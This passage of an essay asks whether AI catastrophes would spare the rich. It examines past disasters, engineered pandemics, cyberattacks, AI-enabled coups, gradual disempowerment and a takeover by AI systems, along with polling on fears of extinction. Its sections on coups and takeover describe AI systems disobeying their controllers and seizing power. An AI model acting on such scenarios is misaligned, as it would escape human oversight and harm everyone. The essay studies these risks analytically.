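Rich people depend on many others who may have good reasons to look after themselves first. Ship crews, for example, have a duty to get passengers off a sinking ship, but Elinder and Erixson found that crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers in the 16 shipwrecks they studied other than the Titanic and the Lusitania. When the Russian river ship Bulgaria sank in 2011, 24 of 32 crew members survived, compared with 52 of 154 passengers.

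Elinder and Erixson found that the Titanic's crew were 14 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, after allowing for sex and other characteristics. Without that adjustment they were 14 points less likely to survive, which makes them seem to have behaved better, but most of them were men. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2008), in *Noblesse Oblige?*, attribute the crew's advantage to better information and easier access to the lifeboats. The crew controlled the boats, while first-class passengers had paid for comfort and a good position on the ship.

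But order doesn't collapse in every disaster. Later studies mostly found that people help each other, although *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster* recounts that the US military officials who funded early disaster research expected civilians to panic and turn on each other. According to the review in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, helping others was by far the main response to Hurricane Katrina, despite news reports of mass violence, and people who had lived through wars cooperated more in experiments than people who had not. The review adds that disease may be different, because helping someone means getting close to them. People may also prefer to help their families and neighbours, so a wealthy employer who lives apart from them may get little help.

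During COVID-19, better-off people could stay at home because enough others kept working, and those workers were at greater risk. Yea-Hung Chen and colleagues (2021) found that deaths among working-age Californians rose by 22% between March and October 2020, but by 39% among food and agriculture workers. A much deadlier disease might have kept those workers at home too. In Moersdorf and colleagues' scenario, a pandemic could shut down the electricity grid this way. Owners of private shelters would face the same problem if their guards stayed away.

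### Is smog democratic?

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that modern industry creates dangers that wealth can't keep out. His best-known line is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He also described a boomerang effect, in which dangers come back to the people who profit from them. For example, rich countries sold pesticides to poor ones, then imported fruit and tea that contained the residues. The book seemed prophetic because it came out within weeks of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, whose fallout reached farms and gardens across much of Europe.

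Beck was less sure of the slogan than many people who quote it. He wrote in the same book that risks tend to collect at the bottom of society while wealth collects at the top, and that rich people can buy some safety. He claimed that buying safety becomes harder as the dangers spread.

Wealth gives people only partial protection from air pollution. Jun Rentschler and Nadezda Leonova (2023) estimated that 7.3 billion people, 94% of the world's population, breathe more fine particles than the World Health Organization considers safe. Four-fifths of them live in low- and middle-income countries, where concentrations are often many times the limit. Within the United States, Christopher Tessum and colleagues (2021) found that people of colour breathe more fine particles than average from nearly every kind of source, whatever their income.

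Rome is a better test of the slogan because its rich residents breathed dirtier air. Francesco Forastiere and colleagues (2007) found that they tended to live in the centre, where there was more traffic. Yet when particles rose by 10 micrograms per cubic metre, deaths rose by 1.9% among people on low incomes and not at all among those on high incomes. The poor were more vulnerable, perhaps because they were in worse health to start with or had worse medical care.

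### Does climate change offer lifeboats to the rich?

In his 2009 essay *The Climate of History*, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that some rich people always escape an economic crisis, but that there are no lifeboats for the rich and privileged in the climate crisis. He cited drought in Australia and fires in wealthy parts of California. He also accepted that climate change would make inequality worse for a time. His main point was that a history of capitalism isn't enough to explain a crisis that affects the conditions for human life in general.

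Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, replied that humanity as a whole did not create the fossil-fuel economy, and that inequality among humans is part of the crisis. They argued that the rich would have lifeboats for as long as human societies existed. As evidence, they contrasted Black and White neighbourhoods of New Orleans after Katrina, Haiti and Manhattan after Hurricane Sandy, and Bangladesh and the Netherlands as the sea rises.

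On deaths, most of the evidence so far supports Malm and Hornborg. Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022) used death records from 40 countries to project how rising temperatures would affect mortality by 2100. Deaths tend to fall in places that are now cold and rise sharply in hot, poor places, partly because people there can't afford air conditioning and other protection. Solomon Hsiang and colleagues (2017) estimated that if emissions stayed high, the poorest third of US counties would probably lose between 2% and 20% of their income by the end of the century. Richer counties would lose less, and some would gain.

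Chakrabarty's examples are better evidence that wealth fails to protect property than that it fails to protect lives. The 2025 Pacific Palisades fire destroyed more than 6,800 buildings in and around one of the richest neighbourhoods in Los Angeles, and twelve people died. Although many residents lost their homes, most had time to leave and somewhere to go, and many could afford to rent while they waited for insurance payments.

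The two sides also have different periods in mind. Chakrabarty was writing about the long history of a species, while the projections mostly stop at 2100 and assume that markets, hospitals and governments will still work. They can't show what would happen to rich people if warming destroyed these institutions. Malm and Hornborg's claim about every future society is just as hard to support, and the sinking of the Lusitania is a reason to doubt it, because the first-class passengers had lifeboats but the crew could not launch them all.

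## Would an AI catastrophe short of extinction spare the rich and powerful?

An AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on infrastructure would probably kill poor people at a higher rate than rich ones, as most past disasters did. Wealth would offer less protection if people lost control of society, because a person can be rich without having power. If a small group used AI to seize power, many rich people would be among those who lost out. If AI systems took power themselves, today's presidents and chief executives would lose the most control, because they have the most now.

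Past epidemics and power cuts are a fair guide to some AI catastrophes. The answer for a takeover by AI systems is much less certain, because it rests only on arguments and a few distant comparisons.

### A pandemic from an engineered pathogen

AI could make it easier to turn a virus into a weapon. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% of the questions correctly on a test of practical virology lab problems, compared with 22% for expert virologists (Götting et al., 2025). A good test score doesn't show that a novice could make a dangerous virus, so the likelihood of a pandemic started this way is very uncertain.

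Frequent flyers might catch a new disease first, especially if somebody released it in a rich city, but poorer people would soon catch it from them. One of the first people to die of COVID-19 in Rio de Janeiro was Cleonice Gonçalves, a 63-year-old domestic worker whose employer had just come back from Italy with the virus.

As with COVID-19, money would probably help most once there was a vaccine, because rich countries could buy the first doses. AI might speed up vaccine design, but countries without vaccine factories would still have to wait for others to sell or give them doses. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted an agreement to narrow this gap. Participating companies would provide the WHO with 20% of the vaccines, tests and medicines they make during a pandemic, at least half of it free. The states still had to negotiate the detailed terms.

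Early government action can protect people better than private money. Wealth had little to do with why American Samoa fared better than neighbouring Western Samoa in the 1918 influenza pandemic. American Samoa's governor restricted the landing of ship passengers, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths. Western Samoa, which New Zealand administered, admitted a ship from Auckland, and about a fifth of its people died.

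### An attack on power, banks and hospitals

AI systems can now find software flaws that human experts missed for decades. Whoever finds a flaw first can repair it or use it to break in. Mafinyani (2026), in *The code that hacks itself*, warns that South African banks share much of their software, some of it very old, so one flaw could let an attacker into many of them at once. Shared software can also fail by accident, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

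Poor people are usually less able to cope with power cuts, even when they don't suffer more of them. When a winter storm cut off power to millions of Texan homes in February 2021, Juan Pablo Carvallo and colleagues used satellite images of night-time lights to see which areas were affected. Areas where most residents belonged to minorities were more than four times as likely to lose power as mostly White ones, whatever their income. But a rich family that lost power could buy a generator or drive to a hotel.

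A rich patient can also go to another hospital, unless the attack has disabled all of them, but many patients can't be moved. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied older Americans who were already in a hospital when criminals locked its computers and demanded a ransom. Their death rate rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100.

An attack on banks might cost the rich more money and still hurt the poor more. The nearest comparison is the 2013 collapse of Cyprus's banks, which was not caused by hackers. Depositors at the country's largest bank lost 47.5% of what they held above €100,000, while smaller savers lost none of their deposits. But the banks closed for almost two weeks, and unemployment, which is hardest on people with no savings, later reached about 16%. If an attack destroyed ownership records, even large fortunes might disappear, though banks keep backups to prevent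 this.

### Who gets the defences first?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join.

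Anthropic did not publish a list of the countries, but Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* repeats 14 names that the Financial Times had reported: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one in the Global South. Anthropic said that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible for protecting as many people as possible, but a bank or power company that serves one small country could never reach that number.

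Governments had to request access to Claude Mythos. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Making of a Mythos* reports that finance officials and central bankers from several countries, most of them rich, were interested in using it to repair their financial systems, and recommends that India modernise its old systems. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* reports that Indian officials and companies had already been in talks with the US government about testing the model.

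Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called his government's access to Mythos "an important step" for its cyber defenders. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* also quotes concerns about depending on an American company. Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority thought Mythos might be more clever marketing than technological revolution. He still thought it showed how vulnerable Canada would be without its own AI capacity.

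In June 2026 even rich US allies lost access to some advanced AI models. The US government ordered Anthropic not to supply certain models to foreign users without a licence (Techzine, *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*). Anthropic withdrew its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users, and *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against the government over the restrictions. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, could not, although Anthropic had invited it to join.

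On 26 June the US government let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, many of them among the country's largest companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). The European Union is far richer than India, but its money did not help ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, get access, because that depended on decisions by Anthropic and the US government.

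People without access still benefit when partners repair widely used software. A fix to the Firefox browser or the Linux operating system reaches users in Malawi as well as in California if they install it, though old or unsupported computers may never get it. Anthropic expected other companies to release similar models, without safeguards against misuse, within 6 to 12 months. An organisation that had not repaired its systems by then would face much better-equipped attackers.

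Cybercrime is already a growing problem in African countries. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) cites a report by INTERPOL, the international police organisation, which drew on information from 36 countries. AI played a part in 55% of the cybercrimes they reported, and reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million, though better reporting may account for some of the increase. Most cybercrime is fraud rather than an attack on a power station, but many of these countries would have had little help preparing for such an attack.

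### A small group seizes power

Taking over a country by force has always required many helpers. Soldiers have to obey orders to shoot and officials have to keep the government running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI able to do this work would remove that obstacle. A head of government could staff the army and the civil service with systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that others then relied on. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup.

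The winners would be the people who controlled the AI systems and those they chose to reward. They might include billionaires, especially the heads of AI companies, but being a billionaire would not be enough. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when police arrested him in 2003, and he spent ten years in prison and lost his oil company. In November 2017 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen detained. The Saudi attorney general later said the state had obtained settlements worth more than $100 billion. Rich people can move abroad, as many rich Russians did, but they can't easily take assets such as factories with them.

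Under a dictatorship that relied on AI, opponents and disfavoured minorities would probably suffer most. Human Rights Watch found that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used a computer program to choose people to investigate, and sent some of them to detention camps. Most of those detained were Uyghurs or members of other Muslim minorities, and the authorities suspected them because of their religion and contacts, not because they were poor. A new dictator with better systems could do the same to any group.

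A commander of an automated army would not be safe either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that an enemy who hacked the army could take control of it rather than just disable it. The AI systems might also stop obeying. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with other goals to seize power, because he would have to trust them and could hardly use other people to keep them in check. If that is right, a human seizure of power might be only a step toward an AI takeover.

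One country could also come to dominate others without a coup. In most economies, output doubles in roughly equal periods, so a country that is a few years ahead keeps the same proportional lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI made growth speed up instead. Suppose that an economy doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and that country A is 5 years ahead of country B on this path. At the start, A is only about 19% richer. Thirty years later, A has doubled three times and B twice, so A is twice as rich. Both are much richer than before, but B is less able to defend itself against A. The example assumes that B stays on the same path, but B might catch up by copying A's technology, or fall further behind if A refused to share it.

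### People gradually lose their influence

AI could also take power away from people without a coup or a disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people reasonably well largely because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles better and more cheaply, rulers and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted.

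Workers would lose before owners. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. At that share, workers in an economy that produces 100 units a year get 60 and owners get 40. If AI tripled output but cut labour's share to 10%, workers' income would fall to 30 units and owners' would rise to 270. The richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of household-owned company shares, so most families could not replace their wages with dividends. Wages might rise for a time before they fell, as they do in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present.

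Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well on shares, government payments or a universal basic income, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to buy necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which people lose paid work and then can't afford what they need to survive. No single AI system would be at fault, so much of the remedy would have to be managing the spread of AI and making sure people's needs were met.

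Oil-dependent countries suggest how governments might act when they don't rely on taxing workers. Qatar has made its citizens rich but gives them little say in government, and most of its residents are migrant workers who get much less of the wealth. Equatorial Guinea also earned a lot from oil, but its ruling family grew rich while most people stayed poor. A country without AI companies might be worse off than either, because it would have nothing comparable to tax when its people lost their jobs to AI.

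Owners of capital could gain for years, but Kulveit and colleagues do not think they would be safe in the end. Owners might not understand what the AI systems managing their money were doing. A government with automated police could also take their property, and nobody else would have the power to object. The rich would lose their influence later than workers, if at all.

This argument may underestimate resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include processes that worsen society's slide towards disaster but leave out those that could slow or reverse it, such as protests, strikes and political movements. He also suggests that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Mass resistance might protect workers, but it could also turn violent, and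 rich people could escape the violence more easily.

### AI systems take control

If AI systems took control against their makers' wishes, leaders would lose their armies and companies, and everyone else would lose the ability to resist. Wealth would probably help little. Shares, bank deposits and land titles are valuable because courts and police enforce them, and the AI systems would decide whether that enforcement continued.

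The Norman conquest of England is one of the clearest historical cases of a takeover that ruined an elite. William of Normandy invaded in 1066, and by the time of his survey of landholding twenty years later, English lords held only about 5% of the land held by lay landowners. Most peasants stayed where they were and worked for new masters, although William's army laid waste to much of the north. The Normans needed peasants to grow food and pay rent. AI systems that could do all the work themselves would not need people in this way, so ordinary people could not rely on their usefulness to protect them.

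Whether anyone would survive depends on the AI systems' goals and how they pursued them, and nobody knows either. The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an enormous disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and some could adapt. The survivors would not necessarily be rich, since a fishing community that grows its own food might do better than a millionaire in a city whose shops had closed.

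The table sets the five scenarios side by side.

| Scenario | Most exposed or vulnerable | What money could do | Who might gain | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | People who must work in person; countries that get vaccines late | Pay for isolation and early treatment | Almost nobody | Past pandemics, though an engineered disease could behave differently |
| Attack on power, banks or hospitals | Hospital patients; people without savings; places with old software | Help while the damage is local or brief | The attackers | Power cuts and cyber-attacks, all much smaller |
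| Small group seizes power | Opponents and disfavoured minorities, rich or poor | Pay for escape, or perhaps for favour | The group, while its AI systems obey it | Past coups and purges, which did not rely on AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Workers without capital; countries without AI companies | Provide an income, perhaps for many years | Owners of AI and other capital, at first | Economic reasoning and oil-rich states |
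| Takeover by AI systems | Everyone; leaders lose the most control | Probably very little | Probably no human group | Argument and distant analogies |

### What billionaires have prepared

Several technology billionaires have prepared for disaster, though seldom for AI in particular. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told The New Yorker in 2017 that he would guess more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of "apocalypse insurance", such as a hideaway, though some of these properties may simply be second homes. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending 12 days there and later bought a large lakeside estate. In 2022 the local council refused him permission to build a lodge on it.

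Mark Zuckerberg's estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai is better documented. In 2023 Wired obtained planning documents that showed an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet (465 square metres), with its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg later played it down as a little shelter, like a basement. Hurricanes strike Kauai, so the shelter doesn't prove that he fears the collapse of society.

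The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) contains the report that links shelters most directly with AI. It describes a meeting in the summer of 2023 at which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of what would happen once everyone got into the bunker. When a researcher asked what he meant, Sutskever replied that the company would "definitely" build a bunker before it released artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, and that entering the bunker would be optional. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its main scientists would need protection. Hao heard the story from people who worked at OpenAI. There is no evidence that the company built the bunker, which would have protected the scientists from other people rather than from their own AI.

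Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to. One of the disasters he worried about was an attack by AI. But when The Wall Street Journal asked about his preparations in 2023, he said none of them would help if AGI went wrong.

A shelter's usefulness would depend on how long the danger lasts. Radiation from nuclear fallout drops to about a tenth of its strength with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after 49 hours it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour. Two weeks underground would avoid most of it, but not the years of poor harvests that a large nuclear war could cause. A shelter could also protect people from a pandemic if nobody brought the infection in and the food lasted until there was a vaccine. It would help much less against a government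 that wanted to find its owner, since builders and planning officials would know where it is. Against AI systems in control of a country's energy and industry, it might protect its owner only for a while, especially if the doors and air filters ran on software.

The wealthy also depend on staff. In *Survival of the Richest* (2022), the writer Douglas Rushkoff describes five wealthy men who asked him how to keep control of their guards after a collapse. They considered locks on the food supply that only they could open, and collars to discipline the guards. Rushkoff doesn't name the men, so readers can't check his account.

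Governments can provide shelter without regard to wealth. Switzerland has about 9 million shelter places, roughly one for each resident, because for decades the law has required builders to provide them or pay towards public ones. Few countries have done anything similar, so where a person lives may matter more than whether she can afford a bunker.

### Could present harms build up into a catastrophe?

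Some researchers think a catastrophe could grow out of the harms AI already causes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economies and governments until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. If Kasirzadeh is right, preventing present harms can also help prevent catastrophe.

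Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea by imagining the world in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Faked news and constant surveillance have destroyed trust. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs, and smaller countries must join one or risk isolation. Then an AI-driven cyber-attack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and riots and regional wars follow. Governments might have coped with one of these crises, but they can't cope with all of them at once.

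The burden would be unequal before the attack, because the people who had already lost the most would have the least left to help them survive it. Suppose the collapse kills 5% of people in households without savings and 1% of everyone else. If 30% of the poorer half of society and 5% of the richer half have no savings, 2.2% of the poorer half and 1.2% of the richer half would die. If job losses had first doubled the shares without savings, to 60% and 10%, the death rates would be 3.4% and 1.4%. The poor would then be about 2.4 times as likely to die as the rich, instead of 1.8 times, although the collapse was just as severe in both cases.

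Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the weaker claim that existing AI could raise the probability of other disasters or make societies worse at responding to them, much as a war between great powers makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely. AI could do this partly by changing the balance of power. Surveillance strengthens governments against their citizens, and competition over AI can make countries less willing to cooperate. Companies have also become harder for governments to control. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Poorer countries would probably have more trouble controlling such companies than Australia did.

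Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that those collapses were regional, whereas the modern world is so connected that a failure in one place can quickly reach others, as COVID-19 did. This makes a global disaster more plausible, though connections also let countries that are still functioning send food and engineers. Jedlička's complaint about missing opposition applies to Kasirzadeh's scenario too, since each problem makes the next one worse and no election, strike or new law stops the decline.

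Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she acknowledges that researchers still need to test how such harms interact. She also accepts that not every social harm from AI could contribute to a collapse. Mass unemployment or insecure power grids plausibly could, but a few dozen wrongful arrests or a fake nude of a schoolgirl almost certainly would not. The case for preventing those smaller-scale harms has to rest on the harm they do to their victims.

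## If everyone could die, does everyone have the same stake?

People have different stakes even though extinction would kill rich and poor alike. Some have more say over the risk, would gain more from AI if extinction never happened, or can wait longer for safer AI. These differences don't imply that only privileged people fear extinction. US surveys find this fear on both the political left and right, and it is about as common among people who have worked in technology as among everyone else.

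### Who takes the risk and who collects

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares advanced AI to a taxi ride in which the driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. The driver would die too, but that doesn't entitle him to jump without the passengers' permission.

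AI companies don't need permission from the people their technology could put at risk. Senator Bernie Sanders said that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI's development (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). Citizens of most countries can't vote for the governments that might regulate these companies. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) reports that 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China.

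The gains would be unequal too. Suppose the rest of a person's life is worth 100 points to her and death is worth zero. If AI succeeds, the value rises to 200 for an AI company's founder and to 110 for a farm labourer. On average, the founder comes out ahead if the risk of extinction is below 50%, but the labourer only if it is below about 9%. Both would die if it went wrong, but the founder has reason to accept a risk between those two figures and the labourer has reason to refuse it.

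A founder who cared only about himself would also ignore everyone else's death when weighing the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, though it calls any such figure very speculative. It also argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. So developers' fear of their own death is only a weak guarantee that they will be careful enough for the rest of us.

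### What waiting costs the old, the ill and the poor

The poor might instead have the most to gain from AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence under human control could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

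Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that successfully launching superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These limits show when the gamble would lengthen the average life, not how much risk is acceptable. His more detailed models often recommend developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully.

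The limit on acceptable risk is higher for people who will die soon anyway. If a successful AI launch added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left would gain years on average at any risk of death below 80% (1 − 5/25), but someone with 60 years left would gain only at risks below 25% (1 − 60/80). Bostrom argues that people with a poor quality of life could also rationally accept more risk, so the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as prioritarians do, strengthens the case for launching sooner.

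This assumes that poor people would get the treatment. Suppose a poor woman with 40 years left had only a 1% chance of getting it. If humanity survived, she would live another 53.6 years on average (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40), so the gamble would raise her life expectancy only if the risk of extinction were below about 25%. For a rich man who was sure to be treated, the limit would still be 97%. Bostrom accepts that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but doesn't address that question in his paper.

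Past medical breakthroughs suggest that the poor would have to wait. Drug combinations made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries from 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than 20 million people with the virus in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving them. Millions of Africans later got the drugs, but by then millions of others had died.

Many poor people also die of conditions that doctors already know how to treat. Nearly five million children under five die each year, a large share from pneumonia, diarrhoea, malaria and complications of birth. More clinics, vaccines and clean water would save many of them without any new discovery. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) similarly argues that AI's effect on poorer countries depends on what is holding them back. If the main obstacle is money or government,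 a few years' delay to superintelligence would harm the poor less than Bostrom's calculation implies.

Häggström's main complaint in a later essay is that Bostrom never mentions consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for a 1,000-year life. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, but one critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it as a general case for speed.

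Requiring consent could also favour going faster. If most of the world's poor and ill people wanted to take the risk, a comfortable minority that stopped them would be making the decision for them. Nobody has asked them, and the closest substitute for a vote comes from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

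### Do privileged people worry more?

Many people other than affluent White men worry about extinction, which contradicts Crawford's guess. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, which together is far more people than there are affluent White men.

How many people are worried depends on the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is easier to agree with than the claim that AI *will* end humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, in which 27% thought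 extinction was likely.

Party politics seems to matter more than privilege. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, and that the figures have since changed to 61% and 44%. The share of liberals who are rich or White can't have risen much in three years, so the news or politics probably caused the increase. Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in general concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that, in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 46% and 59% in 2023.

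People who work in technology don't stand out much either. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reports on another survey, in which 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry. One result does fit the idea that extinction is mainly an insiders' worry. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports on a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, in which 36% of all respondents feared extinction by AI, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about it. That subgroup was probably small, and if it was a tenth of the sample, its margin of error was about nine points.

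Views of AI in general differ by income and sex, usually in the opposite direction from what the critics' claim would predict. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income ones as a benefit. According to Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, older voters and women were especially likely to raise deepfakes and false information. Men and women differ little on jobs. When CBS News (2026) asked 2,059 adults whether AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace workers, 77% of men and 79% of women said yes.

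Opinions about AI differ most by race on harms that some groups have more reason to expect. In a 2021 Pew survey of about 10,000 adults, Black Americans were much more likely than White Americans to expect police to use face recognition to watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more than others. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 45% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy and 17% expected a positive one. Negative was the most common answer in every racial group, age group and level of education.

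Pollsters publicise the extinction results by party far more often than by race or income. The Blaze said it asked Politico for the demographics of its poll and got no reply before its deadline. So a modest class difference in fear of extinction could exist without making the headlines. But older research on other dangers makes it unlikely that privilege increases worry. In a 1994 study of about 1,500 Americans, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that White men rated nearly every hazard as less risky than women and people of colour did.

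Comparisons between countries fit the critics' claim better. In 2024 Ipsos polled 23,685 adults in 32 countries on whether products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. About 83% agreed in China and 80% in Indonesia, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. People in several poorer countries seem more hopeful about AI, though online panels there tend to leave out the rural poor. Ipsos didn't ask about extinction in this question, and there is little comparable polling on it from poor countries.

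### The public and the people who lead the debate

The people who work full time on extinction risk are much less diverse than the people who fear it. Many of the field's funders and researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. In the movement's 2020 survey, 71% of respondents were men and 76% were White. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement. Few people have the time or money to make a career out of this worry, so the privilege may lie in being able to act on it.

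Other people mostly don't act on the risk of extinction. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. Perhaps these voters don't quite believe it, have more urgent problems, or see nothing they could do.

AI researchers worry too, but they are also more hopeful than the public. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. In 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 members of the US public, and 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Men hold more power in the industry, and among the experts in this survey they were also more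 optimistic (63%, compared with 36% of women).

The public's fears also differ somewhat from the best-known warnings about rogue AI. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves.

Extinction warnings don't seem to reduce concern about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read warnings about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. The experiments can't show whether the same is true of lawmakers or research funders.

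### Global South researchers who disagree

Some researchers in the Global South regard catastrophic AI risk as their concern too. Cecil Abungu leads the ILINA Program in Kenya, which trains and supports Africans who work on such risks. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a Canadian think tank, makes the case to governments. An engineered pandemic or an attack on infrastructure would probably kill poorer people at a higher rate, which would give those governments good reason to take the argument seriously.

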